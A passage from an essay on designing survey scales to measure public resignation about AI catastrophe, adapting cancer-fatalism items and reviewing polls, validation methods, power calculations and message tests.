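|---|---|---|
| AI Attitude Scale (original version) | 5 | "I think AI technology is a threat to humans." |
| Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) | 5 | "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind." |
| General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) | 20 | "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence." |
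| Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI) | 16 | "I am concerned that AI will harm humanity and society." |

The ATAI statement comes closest to resignation because it predicts a catastrophe outright. Grassini criticizes the ATAI for emphasizing such extreme outcomes, which is fair if the aim is to measure general attitudes. An extreme outcome is useful for measuring resignation, but the word "will" is a problem. The two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 60% might well give the same answer, even though one of them thinks a treaty would cut the chance to 20%. Each is saying what she expects to happen if things go on as they are. The ATAI's other statements wouldn't separate them either, since they are about fear, trust, job losses and benefits to humanity.

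The GAAIS has separate sets of positive and negative items. The item about shivering with discomfort measures an emotion, as does the AIAI statement about concern. Measuring emotions is a poor substitute for measuring beliefs about what people can do, because a frightened person may write to her senator, while a resigned person may have stopped being frightened. Lohani and colleagues cite research in which people who were afraid of climate change were more likely to intend to take part in activism. Scales that measure only fear of AI, such as the one Kieslich and colleagues published in 2021, have the same problem.

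The AIAI has the most carefully selected items of these scales. Its developers gave 96 statements to 604 US adults in January 2024 and kept eight positive and eight negative ones. They removed two statements about depending on AI too much, because anyone would have to agree that "something bad might happen" if we did. Removing such statements would also have improved Powe's inventory, whose two fear items are hard to deny.

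The developers first tried to put all the statements on one scale from positive to negative, but the negative ones did not fit. In the final version, the positive and negative scores correlated at only −0.29. Many people apparently expect both large benefits and serious harm. All 16 statements are about benefits, dangers, trust or interest in the technology. Someone could agree with every negative one and still believe that good laws would prevent the harm.

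People with more symptoms of depression had slightly more negative attitudes to AI (a correlation of 0.17), but also slightly more positive ones (0.20). Distress may make people pay more attention to both the promise and the danger of AI. A simpler explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, including statements about feeling low. The same habit would make them look fatalistic on a fatalism scale, because agreement counts as fatalism on all but a few items.

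### Pessimism about AI and views on regulation

Polls can't replace a scale, but one recent survey shows why pessimism about AI is a poor measure of resignation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults conducted from June 16 to July 19, 2026. 39% expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, 18% expected it to be positive, and most of the rest expected the good and the bad to be about equal. On regulation, 68% said the government had done too little, 22% about the right amount, and 8% too much.

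Annenberg didn't publish how many people gave both the pessimistic answer and the answer that government had done too little. But if A% of a group gave one answer and B% gave the other, the share who gave both must be at least

A + B − 100

or zero if that number is negative. It can't be larger than the smaller of A and B.

| Group | Expected a negative impact | Said government had done too little | Gave both answers |
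|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 39% | 68% | 7% to 39% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 47% | 74% | 21% to 47% |
| Hadn't used AI in the past month | 54% | 71% | 25% to 54% |
| Used AI often | 29% | 63% | 0% to 29% |

Of the pessimists who hadn't used AI in the past month, at least nearly half thought the government should have done more. The true share is probably much higher, because people who expect harm from something usually want more rules for it.

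Someone who says the government has done too little presumably thinks that doing more would help, so she probably isn't resigned. But she might think that regulation would have worked five years ago and that it's too late now. She might also have been thinking of smaller harms than catastrophe, since 69% of the sample expected AI to harm privacy and 58% expected it to harm employment. A person could want strong privacy laws and still think that no law would stop a superintelligent machine. The survey shows that many pessimists aren't resigned about AI in general, but not how many are resigned about the worst outcomes.

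Annenberg had asked most of the same people the same question about AI's impact four months earlier, in February and March. Among the 1,089 people who gave an opinion both times, the correlation between the two answers was 0.64. The six fatalism items that Esparza and colleagues tested reached 0.71 after only a week, so 0.64 is respectable for a single question after four months. The share who expected a negative impact fell from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Individuals did shift, but the shifts mostly canceled out. A correlation can't show how many of them had changed their minds about AI and how many had just answered a little differently.

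Opposition to new data centers changed much more. In the earlier survey, 49% of people opposed building them in their area, and by the summer 61% did. Some of the opposition was probably about electricity bills, water or noise and had little to do with AI. But residents can try to block a local data center, and opposition to having one nearby grew in a period when people became no more pessimistic about AI.

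## How would the items have to change for AI catastrophe?

The new items would have to specify who might act and which outcome they refer to, so replacing the word "cancer" with "AI" would not be enough. Researchers would also have to measure separately whether people expect that outcome. Cancer items can leave most of this out because people already know who has to take a cancer test and what the test is for.

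Swapping words works well enough to adapt an item from one cancer to another. *Prostate cancer health and cultural beliefs of black men* adapted three items from Powe's inventory, including the statement that if someone has prostate cancer "it is already too late to do something about it". This works because prostate cancer, like any other cancer, involves a patient, a diagnosis and a treatment. An AI catastrophe has no patient who could see a doctor, and no test result would show that it had begun.

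The table adapts seven ideas from the cancer scales. Its AI items and the other new items below are untested illustrations. Respondents would first read a short definition of "AI catastrophe".

| Idea in the cancer item | Literal AI version | What goes wrong | Better version (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predetermination: whoever is meant to get cancer will get it | "If someone is meant to die in an AI catastrophe, they will, no matter what they do." | Extinction wouldn't single anyone out, and one person's precautions really wouldn't help | "Fate has already decided whether there will be an AI catastrophe." |
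| It is already too late to treat someone who has cancer | "If a country has advanced AI, it is already too late to do anything about it." | Some countries already have advanced AI, and nothing corresponds to a diagnosis | "It is too late for anyone to make an AI catastrophe less likely." |
| There's not much you can do to lower your chances of getting cancer | "There's not much you can do to lower the chances of an AI catastrophe." | "You" could mean the respondent or people in general, and the statement is nearly true of most respondents | Two items: "I could help make an AI catastrophe less likely" and "Governments could make an AI catastrophe less likely if they worked together" |
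| Everything causes cancer | "It seems like every kind of AI could cause a catastrophe." | People may be able to reduce a danger that has many causes | "AI could go wrong in so many ways that no precautions would help." |
| Thinking of cancer brings death to mind | "When I think about AI, I automatically think about human extinction." | Someone who works full time on preventing extinction would strongly agree | "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that AI will cause a catastrophe?" |
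| Luck: I will get diseases if I am unlucky | "I will die in an AI catastrophe if I am unlucky." | People who believe in precautions could agree too | "Only luck will decide whether there is an AI catastrophe." |
| God's will: bad things happen because God wills them | "If AI causes a catastrophe, it will be because of God's will." | A person could agree and also believe that God expects people to prevent it | "God will decide whether there is an AI catastrophe, whatever people do." |

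The replacement for the item about death measures how likely people think a catastrophe is, rather than how fatalistic they are. The other items don't measure perceived likelihood. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used a similar question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is precise, but many people would struggle with it. Esparza and colleagues' English items, by contrast, are at about a fifth-grade reading level.

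The items about luck and God concern *why* the outcome is beyond human control. *Associations Between Cancer Fatalism, Causal Attributions, and Perceptions of Benefits and Barriers*, a study of 252 people aged 50 to 75, measured such explanations separately from fatalism. Belief in luck and belief in divine control were also only weakly correlated (0.10) among the students in Texas. A researcher with room for only a few questions could leave out both kinds of item.

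### Who would have to act?

Small changes in whom a question is about can greatly change the answers. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey in which 2,519 US adults rated how risky AI will be for society, the average American and themselves.

| Risk to | Mostly or very risky | Somewhat risky | Not at all or mostly not risky |
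|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 48.6% | 37.0% | 14.4% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| You personally | 24.1% | 34.4% | 41.5% |

Twice as many people gave one of the top two ratings for society as for themselves. People's common tendency to think they are safer than others can explain at most part of the drop, because more than half of it is between society and the average American. Some respondents may have thought that AI could damage elections or the news without doing much to any particular person.

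Extinction would kill the average American too, so someone who was thinking of it should have given similar answers to all three questions, unless she expected it after her own death. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) avoids this problem with the item that AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people", which an 80-year-old could agree with even if she had no fear for herself.

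The Wisconsin questions are about who would be at risk, but the choice of who would *act* probably matters just as much. An item about what "I" can do measures personal influence, and most people should say they have very little, though an engineer at a leading AI company might reasonably answer differently. "People like me" is vague, because the same woman could think of herself as a voter, a mother or a programmer. "Governments" could mean the respondent's own government or all governments together, and a Belgian might have faith in a treaty but not in what Belgium could do alone. "Companies" could likewise mean one company or all of them.

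The word "humanity" makes the item too easy to reject because it seems to cover everyone. If every person on Earth refused to build dangerous AI, there would be none, so even someone who has lost all hope could agree that humanity is able to prevent a catastrophe. Answers would be more informative if the item named a group and a realistic effort, as in "If the US and Chinese governments both tried, they could make an AI catastrophe less likely."

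The items could list several actors side by side and have people rate how much each could do. Research on a different subject suggests that this would help people tell the actors apart. *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues) measured concern for people in the distant future and varied how far ahead respondents had to think. Among 903 people, average agreement was about the same whether the first version they saw asked about 100 years ahead or 10,000. But when about 1,500 other people rated several time spans side by side, the average fell from 79 out of 100 for 1,000 years to 66 for 10,000.

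Side-by-side ratings could also exaggerate differences, because people may feel they are supposed to give different answers. The gap in the Wisconsin survey might have been smaller if each person had answered only one of the three questions. A researcher could check this by showing the full list to a random half of the sample and a single actor to everyone else.

### What is inevitable?

"AI is inevitable" can be a cheerful thing to say. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), executives at several leading AI companies see the technology as just as inevitable as the rise of the internet, and public hostility to it surprised them. An item should therefore make clear which of these claims it is about:

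- Companies will build AI that is smarter than people, whatever anyone does.
- AI will do some serious harm, whatever anyone does.
- AI will cause a catastrophe, whatever anyone does.

Someone could agree with the claim about smarter AI and work on making it safe for that reason. Far too many people would agree with the claim about serious harm. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences, and hardly any of them can have meant extinction.

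Only the claim about catastrophe fits the definition of resignation, but it still makes a poor item because people can disagree with it for two different reasons. They might think a catastrophe is unlikely, or they might expect one but think people could prevent it. These two beliefs need separate items.

The word "AI" also needs explaining. Eom and colleagues described it to respondents with examples including self-driving cars and apps that recommend music. That description suits a survey of general attitudes, but someone thinking of a music app would find a question about human extinction absurd.

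Items may also need to specify a time frame. A person might think that governments could hold off a catastrophe for 20 years but not for 1,000, and she couldn't express that view by responding to "Nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe."

### Conditional items

The item "If companies build dangerous AI, nobody will be able to stop it" is conditional. It closely resembles Powe's definition of cancer fatalism as the belief that death is inevitable *once cancer is present*. The distinction between getting cancer and dying of it carries over well to AI. Believing that companies will build dangerous AI whatever anyone does is different from believing that nobody could control it afterward.

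Agreeing with the conditional item doesn't make someone resigned. Her overall estimate is

chance of catastrophe = chance that someone builds dangerous AI × chance of catastrophe if they do

Suppose a respondent thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will build dangerous AI and a 75% chance of catastrophe if they do, which makes the total chance of catastrophe 60%. She also thinks nothing could lower the 75%, so she would strongly agree with the conditional item. But if a treaty would cut the chance of anyone building dangerous AI from 80% to 20%, the total would fall to 15%, which gives her an excellent reason to campaign for the treaty. The more likely she thinks catastrophe would be once dangerous AI exists, the stronger that reason is.

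To find out whether she is resigned, a researcher would need a second item, such as "Governments could stop companies from building dangerous AI if they worked together." Someone who agrees with the conditional item but rejects this one is much closer to resignation, although she might still place hope in another group, such as the companies themselves.

### People who doubt the danger

Fatalism items about cancer make sense to nearly everyone because hardly anyone doubts that cancer exists, but many people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. In Field's survey, 41% of the AI experts who were less familiar with scalable oversight (research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. In the Wisconsin survey, 41.5% of the public at least somewhat agreed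 that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do.

One of these doubters might disagree with the item "It is too late for anyone to make an AI catastrophe less likely" because she thinks people can always switch an AI off, or agree with it because a risk of zero can't get any smaller. Both answers are defensible, and neither indicates resignation.

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe could easily outnumber everyone else. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most people tended to disagree with extreme negative statements about AI. A low average on a fatalism scale might then mean only that few people in the sample were worried.

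A researcher could first ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, then give the other items only to those above some cut-off, such as 10%. This excludes people who doubt the risk, but the cut-off is arbitrary and the remaining sample might be small. Alternatively, everyone could answer a hypothetical version: "Suppose most scientists agreed that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe within 20 years. Could governments still make it less likely?" Doubters would be guessing about a world they don't expect, but their guesses would suggest who might give up if the evidence changed their minds. The hypothetical version seems better for a general survey, as long as the same people also give their actual estimate of the risk.

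The items should also offer "not sure" as a separate answer, because far more people are likely to be unsure about AI than about cancer. Vrinten and colleagues counted "not sure" as disagreement in their main analysis, and 38% of the Bangladeshi women agreed that it is already too late to treat someone who has cancer. The figure was 58% when the researchers left out the women who weren't sure. The organizers of the Harvard event had people rate their confidence in their estimate, from a pure guess to a firm view, which helps identify people who say 50% only because they have no idea.

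### Four parts and no total

A scale of resignation would need at least four parts. Expected catastrophe is how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Personal influence is whether she thinks she could make one less likely, and collective influence is whether she thinks groups such as governments could. Fixed fate is whether she thinks fate, God or anything else has already settled the outcome.

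Adding the parts together would give very different people the same score, as in the invented examples below. Each part is scored from 1 to 5, and the two kinds of influence are reverse-scored, so 5 means no influence.

| Person | Expected catastrophe | No personal influence | No collective influence | Fixed fate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a catastrophe that nobody can prevent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
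| Leaves everything to fate and expects AI to turn out well | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Expects a catastrophe unless governments sign a treaty | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Has never thought about it and always picks the middle option | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Two people can have the same total score even though only one of them is resigned. The resigned person expects a catastrophe that nobody can prevent. She doesn't believe in fate, and may think AI companies are moving too fast for anyone to stop them. The other person trusts fate and isn't worried at all.

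Resignation requires both expecting a catastrophe and thinking that no group could make it less likely, so a high score on one should not compensate for a low score on the other. The lower of the two scores would therefore be a better summary. It gives 5 to the resigned person, 1 to the person who trusts fate but doesn't expect a catastrophe, 1 to the person who wants a treaty, and 3 to the person who has never thought about it.

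Research on beliefs about the end of the world also supports keeping the parts separate. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a scale by the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues that separately measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad.

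Billet's team gave the scale to 1,409 US adults from a range of religious groups, and nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. Each person then read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI. Those who thought the end was close were more willing to support extreme measures against the risk, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. Those who thought God would cause the end were less willing. Combining the two beliefs into one score could have hidden these opposite results.

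The survey can't show that the beliefs caused these attitudes, and people can support an extreme measure without thinking it would work. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who expect the world to end generally give up. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* defines the scale's control part as how much influence a person has "personally", so the scale doesn't cover what governments or other groups could do, which matters for AI.

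### The Longtermism Beliefs Scale

The seven-item longtermism scale by Syropoulos and colleagues does include collective efficacy. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future is a key moral priority. They describe it as a combination of considering future people, feeling responsible for them and believing that what people do today can help them. The clearest efficacy item is that there are ways to put the distant future on a better path.

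The scale averages its seven answers into one score, so it can't identify people who care about the future but have lost hope. Someone who strongly disagreed with the item about steering the future but strongly agreed with the other six would average 6.1 out of 7. The average among the 402 people in one of the studies was 5.97, so this person would appear slightly more longtermist than average.

Syropoulos and colleagues also tried a plainly fatalistic item: even if we cared about future generations, "there is not enough we can do to shape their lives". They left it out of the final scale because its loading was only 0.41, while the seven items they kept had loadings of at least 0.75. Leaving it out was sensible for a short measure of support for longtermism. In a measure of resignation, a weak link between caring about the future and believing people can change it would be a reason to give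 hopelessness its own subscale.

Another statement in the same study was that human extinction would be good or neutral because "we are doomed anyway". The average answer was 2.59 out of 7, and people who scored higher on longtermism agreed less (a correlation of −0.30). Agreement with this statement does not measure fatalism, because someone who thinks humanity is doomed and is horrified by the idea ought to disagree that extinction would be good or neutral.

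A later study by Syropoulos and colleagues comes closer to what an AI scale would need. They asked 1,098 people whether laws could solve each of six threats to humanity, including AI, and whether new technology could. But they averaged the answers across the threats, which also included nuclear war and natural risks such as volcanoes, so their results don't show how many people thought laws could solve the problem of AI. They also measured how responsible people held themselves, their government, international agencies and everyone in the world for humanity's survival. This doesn't measure how much influence people think each of these has, because someone can hold their government responsible for preventing a catastrophe and doubt that it is able to.

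### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with any statement. The usual remedy is to word half of the items so that agreeing indicates fatalism, and the other half so that agreeing indicates hope.

Suppose a man has no view either way, so he should answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but his habit of agreeing raises every answer to 4. He gives 4 to both "It is too late for anyone to make an AI catastrophe less likely" and "People can still make an AI catastrophe less likely." Reversing his answer to the hopeful item turns that 4 into a 2, so his average is 3, which matches his view.

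The Wisconsin survey included two statements that are nearly opposites. If people had treated them as exact opposites, the share who agreed with one would have matched the share who disagreed with the other.

| Using AI in science and technology will | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make life better for the average person | 45.4% | 28.7% | 25.9% |
| Make life worse for the average person | 34.9% | 30.4% | 34.6% |

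In both cases, agreement is about 10 points higher than it should be. A tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content could explain this, but so could mixed feelings, since AI might give the average person better medicine and a worse job.

Balanced wording has a drawback, because people misread negative statements. In the longtermism research, the three items with the weakest loadings were all reverse-worded, so the fatalistic item may have loaded weakly partly because of its wording. Short, direct wording seems safer, judging by the luck items that Esparza and colleagues tried. "Luck does not exist" had a loading of 0.67 (ignoring the minus sign), close to the 0.69 to 0.76 of the ordinary luck items they kept. A longer denial, that getting what one wants "has little or nothing to do with luck", had a loading of only 0.39, though the items also differ in other ways. For AI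 catastrophe, "Governments could still prevent an AI catastrophe" is better than "It is not true that governments can do nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe."

### Testing how people understand an item

Before using an item in a survey, researchers can test it in cognitive interviews, where people answer the item and then explain what they thought it meant and how they chose their answer. According to Zaidi and colleagues, the developers of HINTS tested the survey's cancer statements this way and ran a national pilot with 172 adults. Vrinten and colleagues tried their English questionnaire on eight women to check that the questions made sense.

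For AI, the interviewer would ask what the respondent imagined when she read "catastrophe", whom she counted as "governments", and whether she was thinking about what they *could* do or what they *would* do. Suppose she agrees that it is too late for anyone to make a catastrophe less likely, then explains that politicians only listen to rich donors. She thinks governments won't act, but she may well believe they could. If several people gave similar explanations, the researcher might add "even if they tried" to the item and test it again.

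Such interviews can miss problems with how researchers interpret the answers. People probably have no trouble understanding the HINTS item "It seems like everything causes cancer," but the problem arises when researchers count agreement as fatalism. An interviewer who tests an AI item should therefore also find out whether people who agree with it think that nothing would help.

### The case for starting from interviews

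If the cancer items need this much rewriting, it may be better to write new ones. A researcher could interview people who expect an AI catastrophe, note their reasons for thinking nobody can prevent it, and write items in their words. Some of those reasons may have no equivalent in cancer research, so rewording Powe's 15 items would miss them. For example, people often say that if one company stops building AI, another will carry on. Others may think that a superintelligent machine would outwit anyone who tried to switch it off.

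Cancer researchers have found this approach worthwhile even in their own field. Although dozens of fatalism scales already existed, Cohen and colleagues began with focus groups totaling 30 people, then tested the resulting items on 252 people and later on another 127. Their questionnaire covers personal resilience, which is not one of the parts of Powe's inventory.

Syropoulos and colleagues drew their first 20 items from popular books on longtermism and later added 11 that ChatGPT had generated. Nearly everyone agreed with the finished items, perhaps partly because the wording came from supporters of longtermism and a chatbot. A scale of AI fatalism that took its wording from famous pessimists could have the reverse problem, with statements so extreme that hardly anyone outside their circle would agree with them.

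The best argument for adapting a cancer scale is that, with similar items for both threats, researchers could find out whether the same people are fatalistic about cancer and about AI. But the better versions in the table differ so much from the originals that a higher score on one than on the other would mean little. A general measure, such as the six fatalism items by Esparza and colleagues, would work better for this purpose because it mentions neither threat and needs no rewording.

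Interviews have weaknesses too. Members of AI safety groups are easy to recruit but have unusually detailed views, so items based on their words might confuse other people. People's reasons may also change with the news, so an item about one company or one failed treaty could be out of date within a year.

On balance, the case for a new scale is stronger. Cancer research would still help with the interviews. Its distinction between getting cancer and dying of it suggests asking every pessimist both whether anyone could stop companies from building dangerous AI and whether anyone could control it once it was built.

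## How could a scale of AI fatalism be tested?

A scale of AI fatalism is useful only if people with high scores later behave differently from people with low scores. Cancer researchers can check this easily through screening. A health service mails someone a bowel cancer test kit on a known date, and the laboratory records whether they return it.

AI catastrophe has no agreed equivalent of a screening test, because even people who expect a catastrophe disagree about what an ordinary citizen should do. Someone who doesn't sign a petition may think that petitions are useless but a treaty would work. She may also leave the signing to others because one more name changes very little, while a patient who skips a test mostly harms herself. Researchers would therefore need to look at several actions.

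### Actions a researcher could observe

Reading is the easiest behavior to record. A survey can end with a link to an article about AI risk, and the researcher can log who opens it. But a resigned person may read about AI every day, so opening the article shows interest in the subject, not a belief that anyone can change the outcome. Intentions are even weaker evidence. For her master's dissertation at Oxford, summarized in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna asked 1,200 Americans how likely they were to look for more information in the next six months. People who had read a frightening or a hopeful article gave higher answers than a control group, but we don't know whether they looked for anything.

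Signing a petition is a better test, because a petition asks somebody, usually a government, to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) shows how to observe signing. British participants talked with a chatbot about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Anyone who then wanted to sign could enter their name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. In the larger of two experiments, people whose chatbot argued for the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral.

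Enough people sign petitions about AI to make signing worth studying. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, in which over a quarter of 3,467 adults signed a real petition for AI regulation. Researchers could also ask people to endorse an existing statement, such as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

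Signing takes almost no effort, though, so a resigned person might sign to register her anger, and a hopeful one might refuse to avoid the emails. Having a chatbot ask people to sign would add another problem. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people who saw AI as riskier were particularly put off by political outreach that used AI, so they might refuse because a chatbot asked rather than because they felt resigned.

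Writing to a representative takes more effort, and few people would bother if they thought politicians couldn't help. Whether people write also depends on how confident they are about writing, and the letter is private, so a researcher can't see whether it was sent. She could provide a form that sends the message through the study's website, but she would miss anyone who preferred to write from home. Asking people afterward whether they had written would invite the same exaggeration as asking whether they had been screened.

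Donations are easy to observe if the researcher supplies the money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a bonus that they could donate to the group behind the petition. At the end of the survey, participants could also switch a donation from that group to another charity. The option to switch suits a study of fatalism because it separates hopelessness from a reluctance to give. A generous person who thinks nothing can prevent an AI catastrophe has a good reason to send the money to a malaria charity instead, but so does someone who thinks the risk from AI is tiny.

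More demanding actions are too rare to measure with an ordinary survey. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington named after the slogan "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies".

### Why support for a policy is a weak test

Many surveys measure support for regulating AI, but a resigned person can support a rule and still expect it to fail. In Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey of British adults, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. So at least 65% gave both answers.

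Most of these people probably aren't resigned. In Diffusion's focus groups, people tended to think the government was competent enough to act but too close to the AI industry to do so. One policy researcher said that giving up on rules because people had given up on government "would be surrender". A resigned person who thinks the laws would be a good idea but hopeless would give the same two answers as she would.

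People can also support action without expecting a catastrophe. The five studies in *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that people in the US and China wanted society to spend much more on preventing human extinction, although the median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%.

The wording of policy questions adds to the difficulty. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how far people agreed that AI "requires regulation", which measures whether they think it should be regulated, not whether they think regulation would work. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people's opinion of existing regulation was one of the best predictors of their support for legal requirements. A resigned person may well think that current rules are far too weak, and so could give the same opinion of them as an activist.

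Support for a policy also doesn't reliably show what people will do. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of chatbot and persuasion method, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination increased agreement with a petition and how many signatures it produced. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so attitudes and actions may still be related, but researchers can't assume that a change in one means a change in the other.

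A better survey would ask people whether they support a policy and then how much they think it would lower the chance of catastrophe if it passed, because only the second answer is relevant to fatalism.

### Opposite reasons for doing nothing

The table divides 2,000 invented people by what they expect and by whether they think any action would make a catastrophe less likely. It also shows how many in each group sign a petition.

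| | Thinks action could work | Thinks no action would work |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects a catastrophe** | Has a reason to act: 90 of 300 sign (30%) | Resigned, sees no point: 5 of 100 sign (5%) |
| **Doesn't expect a catastrophe** | Unconcerned, sees no need: 60 of 1,200 sign (5%) | Unconcerned, sees neither need nor point: 20 of 400 sign (5%) |

The resigned and the unconcerned are equally unlikely to sign, the resigned because they think action couldn't work and the unconcerned because they don't expect a catastrophe. A researcher who ignored whether people expect a catastrophe would find that 10% of those who think action could work sign (150 of 1,500), compared with 5% of those who think it couldn't (25 of 500). Among people who expect a catastrophe, the gap is five times as large. It would be an even worse mistake to assume that people who don't sign are resigned, since only 95 of the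 1,825 are.

Researchers should therefore make comparisons among people who expect a catastrophe, or test whether the effect of fatalism depends on how much danger people perceive, as Mayer and Smith did for climate change.

### Beliefs the scale must be distinct from

A new scale could also predict behavior only because it measures something researchers already have a name for. The most likely candidates are worry, depression, distrust of institutions, the respondent's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and low political efficacy (the sense that one can't influence politics and that officials wouldn't listen).

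| Measure | Someone who scores high on it but isn't resigned |
|---|---|
| Estimated probability of catastrophe | A campaigner who puts the chance at 70% and thinks a treaty would cut it to 10% |
| Worry | A father who loses sleep over AI and keeps calling his senator about it |
| Distrust of institutions | A voter who thinks AI companies control her government and is working to replace it |
| Low political efficacy | An engineer who thinks politicians ignore him but that researchers could make AI safe |
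| Depression | A man who has felt hopeless since his divorce and has never thought about AI |

People can think an AI catastrophe is likely without worrying much about it. *Effective AI Outreach* cites an older US poll in which 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, while fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life. So at least 12% of adults must have thought extinction at least moderately likely without worrying a lot. Some of them may have been resigned, but others may not worry about things that are decades away.

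The scale doesn't have to be unrelated to these measures. Someone who thinks nothing can prevent a catastrophe has a good reason to put its probability higher, for example. But a very high correlation would mean that the scale adds nothing new, and random error can hide this by making correlations look smaller than they are. Researchers can correct for it with

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

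If the scale correlates at 0.60 with low political efficacy, and both measures have a reliability of 0.70, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.86. The new scale would then mostly measure political efficacy, even though its questions mention AI.

Among the students in Texas, fatalism scores had a correlation of 0.20 with depression, which can serve as a rough benchmark. An AI fatalism scale that correlates much more strongly with depression may be measuring general helplessness.

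The stricter test is whether the scale predicts signing or donating among people who score the same on all five other measures. If it doesn't, researchers could use those measures instead.

### How many people a study would need

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a correlation of r at the usual 5% level, they need about

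N = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The link between fatalism and skipped screening is equivalent to an r of about 0.14, which would take about 400 people to detect.

A correlation that small may partly reflect poor measurement. Rearranging the correction for random error gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between AI fatalism and some outcome is 0.30, and the measure of the outcome has a reliability of 0.64, which was the reliability of Annenberg's question about AI's impact when people answered it twice. The table shows how the result depends on the reliability of the fatalism scale.

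| Reliability of the scale | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32, like the two British cancer items | 0.14 | 420 |
| 0.71, like the six fatalism items in Texas | 0.20 | 190 |
| 0.90, an excellent scale | 0.23 | 150 |

If a scale has only two weakly related items, a true correlation of 0.30 would look about as weak as the link between fatalism and screening. This can't fully explain the weak results in cancer research, because many of those studies used longer and more reliable scales, but it is a good reason to measure AI fatalism with more than two questions.

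Rare actions call for much larger samples. If signers and non-signers differ by g standard deviations on the scale, and a share p of people sign, the study needs roughly

N = 7.85 / (g² × p × (1 − p))

If the effect is as large as it is for screening (g = 0.28), the study would need about 400 people if half of them sign, 530 if a quarter do, and 5,100 if only 2% do. They would all have to expect a catastrophe. If 22% of adults do, finding 530 of them would mean surveying about 2,400 people. The 22% is a high estimate, because the poll asked only whether extinction was "moderately likely".

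### What current message tests measure

Several organizations have tested which warnings about AI people respond to, but their results provide little evidence about fatalism. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

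This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them compelling. But the scores are relative, so one of the 18 messages would have come first even if none of them would have persuaded anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't observe whether anyone did. The study also had no control group that saw no messages.

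The survey didn't measure whether people thought anyone could prevent the harms. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate the danger to their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this. Simple disbelief would produce the same low scores. So would resignation, since someone could believe a message about extinction but find it uncompelling because she thinks nothing can be done.

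Their focus groups suggest that beliefs about who can act matter. Participants cared a lot about losing their jobs, but they rarely saw job loss as a political problem and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So job loss might prompt few letters to Congress even though it was the highest-scoring theme.

Social Change Lab's trial went further by including a real petition. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Extinction ranked last in both studies, which makes the result more credible. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to measure intentions and actions but didn't mention beliefs about whether action works.

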